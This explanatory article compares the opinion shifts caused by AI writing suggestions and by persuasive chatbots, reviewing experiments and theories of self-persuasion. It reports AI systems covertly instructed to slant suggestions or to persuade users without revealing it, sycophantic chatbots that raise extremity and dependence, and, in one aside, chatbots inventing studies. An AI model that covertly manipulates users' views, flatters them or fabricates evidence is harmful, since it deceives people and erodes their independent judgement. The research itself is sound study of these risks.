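# Whether AI conversations shift opinions more than AI writing suggestions, and why

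## How an AI tool can shift an opinion, and how the shift is measured

People use large language models, AI systems that produce text by predicting likely next words, in two main forms. Writing suggestions, also called autocomplete or predictive text, appear at the cursor and continue what the user is writing. Conversational assistants, or chatbots, exchange messages with the user. Experiments have shown that both can shift opinions on public questions, but most tested only one form, so it is uncertain whether conversation shifts opinions more, as many people assume, and by how much.

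AI writing suggestions and AI conversations are both common now. *Reactive Writers* (Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues, 2026) describes suggestions at the cursor, in email programs and word processors, as the most common way AI suggestions enter people's writing. Hundreds of millions of people talk with chatbots every week, sometimes about politics, according to *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026).

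### One question, two tools

For example, a parent named Ruth has no firm view on whether schools should use standardised tests. A local forum asks for opinions, and she starts a post. Whoever set up her writing assistant secretly instructed it to favour tests. When she types "Standardised tests are" and stops to think, the assistant suggests "one of the few fair ways to compare schools" in grey text after her words. She can press Tab to accept the suggestion or ignore it and keep typing. The finished post is mostly her own work and leans towards testing.

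Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, built a tool of this kind for an experiment in which people wrote about whether social media is good for society. Whenever a writer paused for three quarters of a second, the tool requested a suggestion and displayed it letter by letter, at a pace meant to resemble a co-writer's typing. The tool also added a hidden line before the writer's text, asking the model to explain why social media is good (or bad). Raters judged that 86% of the full sentences the model offered supported the intended side. Jakesch and colleagues call this influence latent persuasion, because the model makes some views easier to express than others without aiming any message at the user.

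Now suppose Ruth asks a chatbot with the same hidden instruction about tests. It gives her several reasons in favour. When she objects that tests make children anxious, it calls this a thoughtful concern, offers some findings on anxiety and explains why it still favours testing. When she brings up the cost, it gives her figures on that as well. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, ran conversations like this with UK adults on 707 political issues. Each lasted two to ten turns, and the model had instructions to persuade the person to adopt a set position.

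### What differs between the two

The bias is the same in both of Ruth's cases. Almost everything else changes.

| | Writing suggestions | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Who produces the words | Ruth, with phrases from the model that she accepts or ignores | Ruth writes her messages; the model writes the case for tests |
| Reply to objections | None: the model only continues her text | Each reply can take up what she has just said |
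| Length of exposure | As long as the post takes to write | As long as she keeps answering |
| Amount of information | A phrase or a sentence or two at a time | Whole paragraphs, often with facts and figures |
| Persona (a consistent character) | Usually none | Often a name, a tone or stated values |
| Praise | No natural place for it | Common |
| Visible argument | Hard to see, since the text reads as part of her post | She can see that something is arguing with her |

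Some of these contrasts are less sharp than they look in a table. Authorship was mixed in Jakesch and colleagues' experiment, where participants wrote 63% of their sentences without the model's help, wrote about 25% jointly with it, and accepted only 11.5% whole. Suggestions also depend partly on the user's words. In early trials, the model tended to follow writers who argued strongly for the other side, so the researchers had to insert a second hidden instruction just before the writer's latest sentence to steer it back. However, a suggestion cannot respond directly to a user's objection.

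The task in the writing experiment took 5.9 minutes on average, about three minutes less than the conversations that Hackenburg and colleagues ran, which averaged nine minutes and seven turns. The amount of information people received probably differed more. The chatbots made an average of 5.6 fact-checkable claims per conversation, and one model made more than 25 when instructed to rely on facts and evidence.

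Both chatbots and writing assistants can be given a persona. Jakesch and colleagues presented their assistant as a plain support tool, but *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks* (2026) describes an autocomplete system that the experimenters introduced to users as having values, though its suggestions were ten words at most. Praise is more characteristic of chat. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) opens with a real example in which Google's Gemini-3-Pro, asked about an idea for a paper, called it "a strong, timely, and high-impact research topic".

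Few of the people who wrote with Jakesch and colleagues' model noticed its slant. Only 10% of those who already agreed with the model found its suggestions unbalanced, compared with 30% of those who disagreed. With a chatbot, the source at least is obvious. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) found that 98 to 99% of participants knew they had talked to an AI, with or without a label saying so. But knowing this did not tell them what someone had set the chatbot up to do. Participants who had read its actual instructions scored 0.71 points higher, on a seven-point scale, on awareness that someone had tried to persuade them, so the others had evidently missed some of the attempt.

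Real products combine these differences. If Ruth's support for tests rose by three points after the post and by nine after the chat, the six-point gap could come from the facts, the replies to her objections, the extra time, the compliment, or some mixture. Even a much smaller interface change alters what people do. *AnchoredAI* (2025) compared AI feedback in a chat window with AI comments attached to particular passages of a draft, and in one condition writers pasted 186 words at a time from the chat, compared with 69 from the comments. To find out which difference matters, an experimenter has to vary one and hold the rest constant.

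### Measuring an opinion shift

Nobody can observe what Ruth would have thought without the tool, so researchers use random assignment, letting chance decide who uses the tool and who goes into a control group that does not. Suppose 200 people take part, and support for tests afterwards averages 56 out of 100 among those who used the tool and 50 in the control group, an opinion shift of six points. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average in politics, schooling and everything else, so the tool is the best explanation for the difference.

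The meaning of a measured shift depends on what the control group did. In Jakesch and colleagues' study, the control group wrote the same post without AI help, so the comparison subtracts any effect of thinking the topic through while writing. In *DeliberationBench* (2026), the control group chatted with the same bots about travel, which subtracts any effect of using a chatbot. Half of that study's topics concerned AI chatbots, and using one might have changed people's views of them.

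Some figures don't come from a comparison with people who never chatted. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr report a shift of 12.6 points among participants who saw no disclosure, but everyone in the study talked to the persuasive chatbot, so the figure only compares opinions before and after the chat. If people who never chatted would have moved up by two points (an invented figure) when asked again, the chatbot would account for 10.6 points of the shift. The study's main comparison does not have this problem, because it is between people randomly assigned to see different disclosures.

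Researchers also choose whether to ask for people's opinions only at the end (an after-only survey) or at both the start and the end (a before-and-after survey). In a before-and-after survey, if Ruth's group goes from 48 to 57 while the control group goes from 48 to 50, the shift is seven points. *Repeated Measure Designs are Superior for (Most) Experimental Survey Research Applications* (Jordan, Ollerenshaw and Trexler, 2025) describes the usual worries about asking twice. The first question may prime people to think about certain considerations, people may stick to their first answer to look consistent, and they may guess the study's purpose and give the answers they think the researchers want. But asking twice gives a more precise estimate, so a before-and-after study needs only 200 to 600 people to detect a small effect reliably, compared with about 1,000 for an after-only study.

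Clifford, Sheagley and Piston (2021), in *Increasing Precision without Altering Treatment Effects*, found across six studies that asking people's opinions before and after tends to give the same results as asking only afterwards. Jordan and colleagues repeated the test with 13,163 people and found that asking beforehand shrinks the measured effect slightly, though not by enough to outweigh the gain in precision. Hackenburg and colleagues asked before and after in their study of chatbots, while Jakesch and colleagues, who studied writing suggestions, asked only afterwards to avoid committing people to a view in advance. If anything, this difference makes the chatbot effects look slightly smaller. Jakesch and colleagues did ask people at the end to recall what they had believed before writing, and the suggestions had shifted even those recalled views by 14% of a standard deviation.

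Studies measure opinions on different scales. On a five-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", a shift might take the average from 3.0 to 3.3. Many chatbot studies use a scale from 0 to 100 and report the difference in percentage points, so a move from 50 to 56 is six points. Percentage points are also used to compare shares of people. If 40% of the control group favours tests and 46% of the tool's users do, the difference is also six percentage points, but it doesn't measure how far any one person moved.

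To compare results across scales, researchers use a standardised effect, written d. This is the difference between the groups divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely people's answers spread. A shift of 0.3 on the five-point scale gives d = 0.25 if the standard deviation is 1.2, as does a shift of six points on the 0 to 100 scale if the standard deviation is 24. Jakesch and colleagues scored the opinions in people's posts from -1 to 1 and found a difference of 0.29 with a standard deviation of 0.58, so d = 0.5. The shift in people's later survey answers was less than half as large. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr report 3.7 points as equivalent to d = 0.15, which implies a standard deviation of about 25.

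The value of d depends on how much opinions vary within the sample. Among people who mostly agree with one another, with a standard deviation of 12, the same six-point shift gives a d of 0.5, twice as large as before.

The size of a shift in points depends on the sample in a different way, because people who already agree have less room to move. The average shift across Hackenburg and colleagues' conditions was 9.4 points, but 15.2 among people who began by disagreeing. In *The persuasive power of large language models* (2026), the AI always argued against the participant's starting position, and the researchers flipped the scores so that higher meant closer to the AI's position. Someone who went from 80 to 60 in favour of a proposal would count as moving from 20 to 40. A figure from that design is not directly comparable with one from a study in which the AI argues the same side to everybody.

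### Three outcomes that are easy to confuse

Besides moving towards the AI's position, a person can become more extreme in the one they already hold, and the usual measure can miss this. Suppose Ruth stands at 70 on testing and her neighbour at 30, and each talks to a chatbot that agrees with its user. Ruth ends at 80 and the neighbour at 20. The average is still 50, so a study measuring average movement in one direction would show no effect, even though both are now further from the middle.

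*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* reports three experiments with 3,285 people. Brief conversations with sycophantic chatbots, which agree with and validate the user, made people more extreme in their views and more certain of them. Chatbots that challenged people had the opposite effect.

Liking or trusting a tool is a separate outcome from opinion change, and one can vary without the other. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, had 200 people discuss three policy topics with one of four versions of the same chatbot. People rated the version that put accuracy ahead of agreement as less respectful and less satisfying than the others. How often they changed their opinions did not differ significantly between versions, but with about fifty people per version, the study could have detected only a fairly large difference. In a smaller experiment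 with 83 people, Song, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots*, found larger opinion shifts with a chatbot that consistently opposed the user than with one that agreed. They warn designers of a trade-off with user experience and trust.

A high satisfaction score is poor evidence that a chatbot has persuaded anyone. Satisfaction may still matter over time, because people go back to tools they like. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), people rated themselves 13% more likely to use a sycophantic model again for similar questions. A single-session experiment cannot measure the effect of those return visits.

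### Three explanations

Jakesch and colleagues considered three ways writing suggestions alone might shift opinions: behavioural, informational and normative influence. The same three are used to explain how chatbots persuade, so none is by definition specific to one interface. The behavioural explanation is that people who put a view into words, even partly borrowed ones, come to hold it more strongly because they wrote it themselves. The informational explanation is that people change their minds because the AI gives them facts and arguments they had not considered. A chatbot can supply many of these and tailor them to each objection. The normative explanation is that people treat the AI somewhat like another person and move towards its view out of deference, courtesy or a wish for its approval.

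## The view that writing suggestions persuade because the user does the writing

The behavioural explanation comes mainly from a group of researchers that includes Maurice Jakesch, Mor Naaman and Sterling Williams-Ceci. They argue, roughly, that people tend to believe the cases they make themselves. If a chatbot tells Ruth that standardised tests are fair, she knows it is arguing with her and can push back. But if her writing assistant suggests half a sentence in favour of tests and she presses Tab to accept it, she has had no argument to push back against. Her next sentence has to follow from that one, and by the end of the post she has made a case for tests herself.

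This view holds that writing the words changes the writer's mind, and that persuasion works better when nobody seems to be arguing. The evidence for the first claim is fairly good, though it needs some qualification. The evidence for the second is weaker.

### The social media experiment

Jakesch and colleagues had 1,506 people in the United States write a reply of at least five sentences to a mock-up of a Reddit discussion on whether social media is good for society. They randomly assigned 507 people to write alone, 508 to write with an assistant that favoured social media, and 491 to write with one that criticised it. Both assistants ran on GPT-3, an OpenAI language model. The researchers chose a topic on which few people have entrenched views, and they deliberately made the slant strong to find out what such a tool could do.

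The hidden instructions worked less well once a participant had begun a sentence. Only 62% of the model's completions of half-written sentences supported the intended side, compared with 86% for full sentences. Participants who had already begun a sentence kept some control over what it said.

The posts shifted substantially toward the assistant's view. In the control group, 28% of sentences argued that social media is good and 38% that it is bad. People with the favourable assistant were about twice as likely as the control group to argue that it is good, and people with the critical assistant were about twice as likely to argue that it is bad. Some paid participants evidently pressed Tab just to finish sooner, which inflated the effect. On the researchers' scale from -1 to 1, the gap from the control group was 0.38 among people who finished in under 160 seconds and 0.20 among those who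 took four to six minutes, so people who took their time still wrote posts that leaned toward the assistant's view.

Opinions changed less. In a survey after the writing task, 35% of the control group said social media is good for society and 33% said it is not. Among people who had used the favourable assistant, 45% said it is good, a standardised effect of d = 0.22. The critical assistant had an effect of d = 0.19 in the other direction. These effects are small by the usual conventions, though people had used the tool only once, for a few minutes.

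Few participants felt that the model was trying to influence them. Among those whose views it contradicted, more than half still agreed that its suggestions were balanced and reasonable, and only 15% denied that it was knowledgeable. About 34% of those who shared the model's view said that it had inspired or changed their argument, compared with about 20% of those who did not. The division between these two groups is imprecise because it is based on participants' recalled opinions, which the suggestions had also shifted. Only about 14% guessed that the study might concern the assistant's effect on opinions, so few can have changed their answers just to please the researchers.

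Jakesch and colleagues doubt that new information explains the whole shift. The posts favored the model's position from the first sentence and did not favor it more strongly as they went on, whereas arguments that convince people ought to take effect gradually. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because a slanted suggestion affects the first sentence as soon as the writer accepts it, whether or not it has convinced anyone, and the researchers did not ask for opinions halfway through. They also doubt that courtesy or deference had much effect, since participants' comments gave no sign that they felt obliged to go along with the tool. The experiment did not include a group that read the model's arguments without receiving them as writing suggestions.

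### Reading the arguments and meeting them at the cursor

Williams-Ceci, Jakesch, Naaman and three colleagues added such a group in *Biased AI writing assistants shift users' attitudes on societal issues*, published in *Science Advances* in March 2026. Dolan (2026) covers the paper's two experiments in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*.

In the first experiment, 1,485 people wrote a short essay on standardised testing in education. A control group wrote unaided. Another group wrote with suggestions of about 24 words from GPT-3.5, a later OpenAI model, which the researchers had set up to favour testing. A third group read a fixed list of the AI's arguments before writing without suggestions. Everyone then answered a survey that included questions on unrelated topics to hide the study's purpose.

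People answered on a scale from 1 for no to 5 for yes, with 3 for "not sure", according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. Those who used the suggestions ended nearly half a point closer to the AI's side than the control group. Half the group moving one step, say from "not sure" to a mild yes, would produce a shift of about that size. The list had a weaker effect than the suggestions.

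In the second experiment, 1,097 participants each wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. The assistant, now running on GPT-4, leaned liberal or conservative depending on the topic. The main improvement was that the researchers had asked for participants' views weeks earlier, so they did not have to rely on recollection. People who saw slanted suggestions moved from their earlier views towards the AI's side, while the control group did not move.

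The list group matters because suggestions contain arguments as well as opinions, and a new argument might change someone's mind even if they aren't writing. In an example from Science News, a participant typed "In my view" and the assistant continued with a call to make the death penalty illegal, citing the US constitution's ban on cruel and unusual punishment. People who read the same arguments in a list shifted less than people who saw them as suggestions while writing. This is the best single piece of evidence that seeing the text at the cursor adds to the arguments' effect.

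The difference between the two groups does not show that writing suggestions persuade through authorship, because people in the list group wrote essays too. They read the arguments once, all together, before they had any use for them, while the suggestions group saw arguments one at a time, just when they had stopped to look for something to say. The difference could come from timing, from repetition, or from people skimming lists. Dolan gives the direction of the difference but not its size. If the list produced most of the shift, then most of the effect would still come from information.

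Another result counts against the simplest version of the theory. In the first experiment, roughly 30% of the people who saw suggestions accepted none of them, but their opinions shifted as well. Writing the suggested words can't explain that shift. The comparison is imperfect because people chose whether to accept suggestions, though this probably made a shift harder to detect. The 2023 experiment showed that people who disagree with a model accept fewer of its suggestions, so this 30% may well have started out further from the AI's position than the control group did.

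The warnings count against the other claim, that people shift because they don't feel argued with. In the second experiment, the researchers told some participants before they wrote that the assistant was biased, and told others straight afterwards. Neither warning reduced the shift. Williams-Ceci told Dolan that this was a great surprise, because similar warnings have had some success against misinformation. About three-quarters of the people who wrote with the AI called its suggestions reasonable and balanced, so unawareness of the bias was certainly common. But if people shifted because they were unaware of the bias, telling them about it should have reduced the shift at least a little.

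The claim that people's opinions shift because they don't notice the slant could still be right. Ruth may know that a tool is slanted without feeling that any particular suggestion is influencing her. Williams-Ceci wonders whether a warning would have to appear alongside the suggestions to work. The wording may matter too. Science News compares the warning to the small print that tells users a chatbot can make mistakes, whereas Naaman, in Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn't just change how you write*, recalls telling people to be careful because the AI was going to be biased. The warning would test the claim fairly well if it was explicit, but poorly if it was vague. So far, there is solid evidence that people fail to notice the slant, but little evidence that this is why their opinions shift.

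### What happens between a pause and the next sentence

Bhat and colleagues, who include Jakesch and Naaman, describe a process they call reactive writing, which may explain how someone who never accepts a suggestion could still end up closer to the model's side. They based the description on interviews with 19 people who had just written about social media with a slanted assistant. Each person watched a replay of the session, and the interviewer paused it at key moments to ask what they had been thinking.

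The process begins when a suggestion interrupts the writer's thinking. Writers often pause to look for their next idea, and the pause triggers the suggestion. "Well, now I'm not thinking about what I'm writing," said one interviewee, a trained writer. "I'm reading the sentence." The interviewee started typing fast enough to keep the suggestions from appearing.

The writer then judges the suggestion. Ruth now asks herself only whether she agrees with this sentence about tests, which takes less effort than working out what she thinks about them. Many interviewees accepted whatever they broadly agreed with or could not fault, and polished prose made them more willing to accept it. One had meant to write mainly about the benefits of social media but accepted critical suggestions about fake news, mental health and harassment because "they weren't wrong".

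A much larger study also suggests that people readily accept text an AI writes for them. In *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026), 1,501 UK adults gave their opinions on political propositions, received AI-written paragraphs based on those opinions, and could edit each paragraph until it reflected their view. They edited only 23% of the paragraphs, mostly lightly. However, the paragraphs started from each person's own stated opinion, so there was less to object to than in a deliberately slanted suggestion.

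After accepting a suggestion, interviewees added reasons and examples from their own lives and changed words to sound more like themselves, but they usually kept its framing. Ruth might accept "one of the few fair ways to compare schools" and then describe how her sister chose a school, using her own story to support the model's point. Bhat and colleagues connect this with research on self-persuasion, which has found that arguments people produce or develop themselves influence them more than other people's arguments, especially when they feel free to choose. The interviewees felt free, although they could not choose which ideas the model suggested. One admitted drifting from a neutral starting position but was not troubled by it, because they could always have taken the words back.

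Even a rejected suggestion could affect what someone writes. Two interviewees who disliked the model's overly positive description of social media wrote replies to it, so the description still determined what they wrote about. But this doesn't necessarily move people toward the view in the suggestion. Someone who writes a rebuttal practices arguing against that view, and might end up disagreeing with it more than before.

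To look for these patterns in more people, Bhat and colleagues analyzed the logs of the 2023 experiment, keeping 1,291 sessions, 462 of them from the control group. Because it uses data from the same experiment, their analysis helps explain the original result but does not replicate it. People who wrote with the assistant took about 31% of their text from it, yet they finished only about 7.5% sooner than the control group, in roughly 250 seconds against 269. Suggestions were on their screens for about 110 seconds. The researchers calculated that suggestions would have been on screen for 72 seconds in the control group, had there been any, and they attribute the difference of around 40 seconds to reading and judging the suggestions.

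They also sorted the suggestions and the posts into 20 topics. "Addiction and distraction" made up 18.6% of the critical assistant's suggestions and 14.5% of its users' text. Across all topics, people who saw at least one suggestion on a topic had 3.97 times the odds of writing about it, or 1.65 times when the researchers counted only words that people had typed themselves. If 20% of people would mention addiction without any prompting (an invented figure), multiplying the odds by 3.97 would raise that to about 50%, and multiplying them by 1.65 would raise it to about 29%.

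The figure for self-typed words is more interesting because it suggests how a model can steer a writer who accepts none of its text. But the assistant continues whatever the person is writing, so a post already about addiction will prompt suggestions about addiction, and some of the association must come from the writer's topic shaping the suggestions. The comparison between randomly assigned groups gives firmer support. People with the critical assistant devoted more of their posts to addiction, bullying and loneliness than the control group did.

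If the account is right, it should matter whether a person has settled on an idea before the first suggestion arrives. Naaman evidently thinks it does, since he told Science News that he turns to AI for help only after writing down his own thoughts.

### Whether accepting more text means shifting further

If people are persuaded by writing the model's words, those who accept more of its suggestions should shift further. Jakesch and colleagues report that the model strongly influenced participants who accepted suggestions often, and they take this as evidence for the behavioural explanation. However, people who already agree with a model accept more of its suggestions, so frequent acceptors would hold views closer to the model's even if accepting suggestions had changed nothing.

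A separate team, Liu, Lee and Bai (2026), looked for a similar pattern in *Writing with AI Can Reduce Gender Bias in Hiring Evaluations* and did not find it. They had 672 people read equally strong CVs from two applicants for a financial analyst job, Jennifer and John, and write an evaluation of each with autocomplete. Suggestions about John were always neutral, while those about Jennifer stressed her competence, her warmth or neither, depending on the participant's group. Participants accepted 73% of the suggestions about Jennifer, and their wording closely followed the slant.

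Participants' judgements shifted less reliably. People who had seen the competence suggestions rated Jennifer as less warm and less friendly than the neutral group did. On average, they offered her $356 less than John, while the neutral group offered her $984 less. Only the $984 gap was statistically significant, but that does not show that the suggestions closed the gap. Hiring decisions did not differ reliably, with 44% choosing Jennifer after the competence suggestions and 41% after the neutral ones.

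Neither the number of suggestions a person saw nor the number they accepted was consistently related to the salary they offered Jennifer or to their choice of candidate. This fits with the standardised testing experiment, where people who accepted no suggestions also shifted their opinions. In both cases, the amount of text a person takes from the model is a poor guide to its influence. One weakness of the hiring study is that participants' evaluations stayed on the screen while they rated the candidates' traits, so some may have consulted what they had written without having changed their minds about anyone.

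### Three ways that writing could change a mind

Williams-Ceci told Dolan that the autocomplete experiments "were not designed to pinpoint a specific cognitive mechanism", and named three candidates from older psychology.

Cognitive dissonance is the discomfort of holding two thoughts that conflict. The psychologist Leon Festinger proposed in 1957 that people try to get rid of it. Suppose Ruth doubts that tests are fair and then notices that she has just praised them in writing. One way to ease her discomfort is to doubt their fairness less. This should happen only when she has written against her own view, and the effect should be strongest when she has no excuse for doing so.

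Self-perception theory, which Daryl Bem set out in 1972, explains the shift without discomfort. It holds that people without a firm opinion infer one from their own behaviour, much as an onlooker would. Ruth rereads her post, sees that it favours tests, and concludes that she must favour them.

In biased scanning, a person who takes on the job of arguing for a position looks for points in its favour, which makes her more likely to accept it, as McGraw Hill's *Cognitive Dissonance Theory* explains. With autocomplete, the model supplies many of these points. Ruth has spent ten minutes working with arguments for tests, so those are the ones she remembers when she gives her opinion in the survey.

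| | Cognitive dissonance | Self-perception | Biased scanning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who should shift most | People who wrote against their own view | People with no firm view | People who thought most about the suggested arguments |
| If Ruth accepts no suggestions | No shift, unless her own words lean the model's way | No shift, unless her own words lean the model's way | A shift, if she considered the arguments |
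| If Ruth learns of the slant | A smaller shift, since she has an excuse | A smaller shift, since her post is a worse guide to her opinion | Much the same shift, since the arguments are still in her mind |

Research that did not involve AI provides good evidence that writing against one's own view can change it. Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues (2024), in *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance*, ran the same experiment with 4,898 students in 39 laboratories across 19 countries. Some students wrote an essay in favour of a policy that students tend to dislike, in most places a rise in tuition fees, and others wrote on a neutral subject. Those who wrote for the policy ended up more favourable to it than the others.

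The experiment also varied how free people felt. The researchers reminded some of the students who wrote for the policy that taking part was voluntary, and told the rest to write. According to dissonance theory, the students who felt free should have shifted more, because they had nobody else to hold responsible, but the two groups did not differ significantly. The 1983 experiment that the project was modeled on had found a very large effect (d = 2.40), but with only ten people in each group.

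The project's two leaders differ in emphasis in the Association for Psychological Science's *Multilab Replication Challenges Long-held Theories on Cognitive Dissonance*. Willem Sleegers says the difference from the neutral essay tends to support the core of dissonance theory, while David Vaidis stresses that the results cast doubt on this kind of experiment as evidence for the theory. The missing effect of choice is also a problem for self-perception theory, because an essay written to order is a poor guide to the writer's opinion. It is consistent with biased scanning, since students think through the arguments for higher fees whether or not they volunteered.

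The autocomplete results also favor biased scanning, which explains more easily than its rivals why people shifted even when they accepted no suggestions or had learned of the slant. This is an interpretation rather than a test. A person who accepts no suggestions may still write a slanted essay in her own words, and any of the three mechanisms could then explain her shift. A participant who hears a warning may also not believe that it applies to her.

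The evidence for biased scanning is also mixed. In a 1959 experiment, Festinger and James Carlsmith paid students either one dollar or twenty to describe a dull task as interesting, and the students who got one dollar changed their opinion of the task more. If a bigger reward makes people search harder for arguments, the students who got twenty should have changed more. Irving Janis and Barry Gilmore replied in 1965 that overpaying people makes them feel suspicious and guilty, which reconciles the theory with the result but adds an assumption. *The Role of Biased Scanning in Counterattitudinal Advocacy* reports two experiments from 1977 in which the size of the payment affected neither which arguments people attended to nor their attitudes. When participants had time to hear everything, they went first to the arguments for their own side. Autocomplete may prevent this, because the tool decides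 which arguments appear.

The experiments with writing assistants cannot show which of the three mechanisms is responsible, because all three bring people's opinions closer to the suggestions, which is what the researchers measured. The second 2026 experiment also recorded people's earlier views, but this is of limited help. Dissonance should move opponents most, but opponents also have the most room to move under any mechanism. A better test would record how firmly people held their views beforehand, ask them afterwards which arguments they remembered, and give some of them a convincing excuse for what they had written.

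### Strong slants and single sessions

These findings come from models with a strong, deliberate slant. Jakesch and colleagues expect the opinions of most commercial tools to be less definite and more subject to chance, and Bhat and colleagues add that frequent suggestions at the cursor make the effects easier to see than in a less intrusive tool. The three main studies are also not fully independent, since Jakesch, Bhat and Naaman co-wrote all of them and two share a dataset.

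However, participants used the tool only once, while a real user might write with it every day. Millions of people may also use the same model, so small shifts in one direction could add up. Naaman told Science News that changing 20,000 minds in Pennsylvania would be enough to flip an election. The arithmetic is fair, but the claim assumes that a shift on a survey question lasts until polling day and changes how people vote.

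Nobody has shown that the shift in opinion lasts even a week. In the second 2026 experiment, the researchers asked for opinions weeks before the essay but measured only the short-term effect afterwards. Jakesch and colleagues described the shift as probably transient when explaining why they thought their study did participants little harm. The effect of months of use is also unclear. Two of the people Bhat and colleagues interviewed trusted the assistant within a single session and began pressing Tab before they had read the whole sentence. Three others found it constantly intrusive, and people like them might switch it off.

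## The view that dialogue persuades by answering the person with facts

According to the informational explanation, conversation has an obvious advantage over text that is the same for every reader. A leaflet's writer has to guess what Ruth doubts about standardised tests, whereas a chatbot can answer the doubts she states with relevant facts. Hackenburg and colleagues hold a version of this view. They found that conversations persuade more than short messages, and they attribute much of a chatbot's persuasiveness to the amount of information in its replies.

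These results are good evidence that facts persuade, but much weaker evidence that facts do so by answering what the person has just said.

### An objection, an answer and a narrower objection

Suppose Ruth tells a chatbot that she opposes standardised tests because they mostly measure how well off the parents are. The chatbot, instructed to favour tests, agrees that scores rise with family income but adds that teachers' grades do too, and that tests can identify able children whom their teachers have overlooked. This reply addresses Ruth's own reason for opposing tests, whereas a leaflet might have offered an unrelated argument for them.

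She thinks about it and writes that this may be true of sixteen-year-olds, but an eight-year-old's score depends on what sort of morning the child has had. This doubt is narrower than the one she started with, since she now objects only to testing young children. The chatbot then describes a study in which most eight-year-olds got nearly the same score when they took a test again a month later. (The study is invented for this example. A real chatbot might invent one too.)

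Each reply addressed one of Ruth's objections, and her next message showed which one remained. A 200-word leaflet might cover cost, anxiety and cheating without mentioning income. Even if it did, its writer could not have known that her remaining doubt would be about eight-year-olds. A writing suggestion could not have answered that doubt either.

Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber, whose work Hackenburg and colleagues cite, argue that people reason best in this kind of back-and-forth, where each side has to answer the other's objections. Researchers who study politically motivated reasoning are more sceptical that facts persuade. They argue that people judge evidence by whether it suits their political side, so Ruth would respond to the study on eight-year-olds by finding another objection.

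Unlike a leaflet, the chatbot in this example picks facts that fit her objection and gives her more facts overall. If conversation persuades better than a leaflet in an experiment, either difference could explain the result.

### Conversations compared with 200-word messages

Hackenburg and colleagues published their three experiments in *Science* in December 2025. They report 76,977 UK participants, but this includes 42,357 different people because some took part more than once. The 19 models ranged from one with half a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to GPT-4.5 and Grok-3, which were among the most advanced at the time.

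Before the chat, participants also wrote down the reasons for their opinions. The model had instructions not to reveal that it was trying to persuade them. People in the control group chatted about nonpolitical topics, such as cats or working from home.

In two of the experiments, the researchers randomly assigned some people to read a message of about 200 words instead of having a conversation. A message written by GPT-4o shifted opinion by 6.1 points, and a conversation with GPT-4o shifted it by 2.94 points more. A message written by GPT-4.5 shifted opinion by 6.9 points, and a conversation shifted it by 3.60 points more. The reported advantages are 41% and 52%, although 2.94 is closer to 48% of 6.1.

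People were randomly assigned to talk or read, so the conversations did cause the extra shift. But the conversations differed from the messages in several ways. They lasted nine minutes on average, while most people can read 200 words in about one minute, and they probably contained more information. People who talked also wrote several messages of their own, so the behavioural explanation could account for some of the difference.

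The model was also told to use a particular persuasive strategy, such as storytelling, in most conversations, while the model that wrote the static messages was told only to persuade. This probably matters little on average, since some strategies made the model more persuasive and others made it less so. However, nobody read a static message from a model told to rely on facts and evidence, the strategy that worked best.

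Conversation with an AI does not seem to be persuasive in itself. In the first experiment, the smallest model shifted opinion by 1.2 points, which was not reliably different from zero, while GPT-4o shifted it by 8.4. People sent the small model about 6.5 messages each and GPT-4o about 7.5, so the small model had nearly as many chances to answer them. GPT-4o's static message was about five times as persuasive as a conversation with the small model.

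Not every study has found an advantage for conversation. In *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) report that interactive messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that their study was much larger, which makes a three-point difference easier to detect.

A month after the first experiment, the researchers asked participants about the same policies again. They report that between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained. Their supplementary tables also include the participants who read the static message.

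| | Shift straight after (points) | Shift a month later (points) |
|---|---|---|
| First GPT-4o conversation | 8.80 | 3.17 |
| Second GPT-4o conversation, on a wider set of issues | 8.99 | 3.75 |
| 200-word message from GPT-4o | 6.05 | 3.00 |

People who read the message kept about half of their shift, compared with just over a third for people who had the first conversation. Conversation's initial lead had almost disappeared, and the drop was statistically significant (p = 0.019). For comparing conversation with other forms of AI influence, this is arguably the study's most important result, yet the main text does not discuss it. The result comes from one model and ten policies, and the later figures have margins of error of plus or minus 1 to 1.5 points, so a modest lead may have survived. Still, a company or campaign that wanted a lasting effect might do about as well with a one-minute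 message as with a nine-minute chat.

### Why some conversations persuaded more than others

To find out what makes a conversation persuasive, Hackenburg and colleagues randomly gave the models one of eight instructions. The basic instruction was only to be as persuasive as possible. Others were to tell stories, appeal to the person's moral values, or give evidence that other people agreed. Under the information prompt, the model was to lead with its best evidence, cite studies, and concentrate on facts the person was unlikely to know.

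The information prompt shifted opinion the most, by 10.60 points, which was 27% more than the 8.34 points for the basic prompt. The next best instruction added only 1.37 points to the basic prompt's effect. This randomised result is evidence against the idea that facts don't change minds on political questions.

The results for deep canvassing fit less well with the idea that chatbots persuade by answering people. In deep canvassing, a technique from door-to-door campaigning, the canvasser asks open questions, listens, and reflects back what the person has said before making any argument. Of the eight instructions, it made the most use of the person's own reasons, yet it persuaded people less than simply telling the model to be persuasive. In the first set of conversations, people sent more messages under deep canvassing than under the information prompt (about 7.7 each versus 6.7), but they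 changed their minds less.

This does not show that listening is a poor way to persuade. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that such techniques may work less well when an AI uses them, for example because people think an AI has less empathy. A model that uses its first few turns to ask questions also has fewer turns left for evidence.

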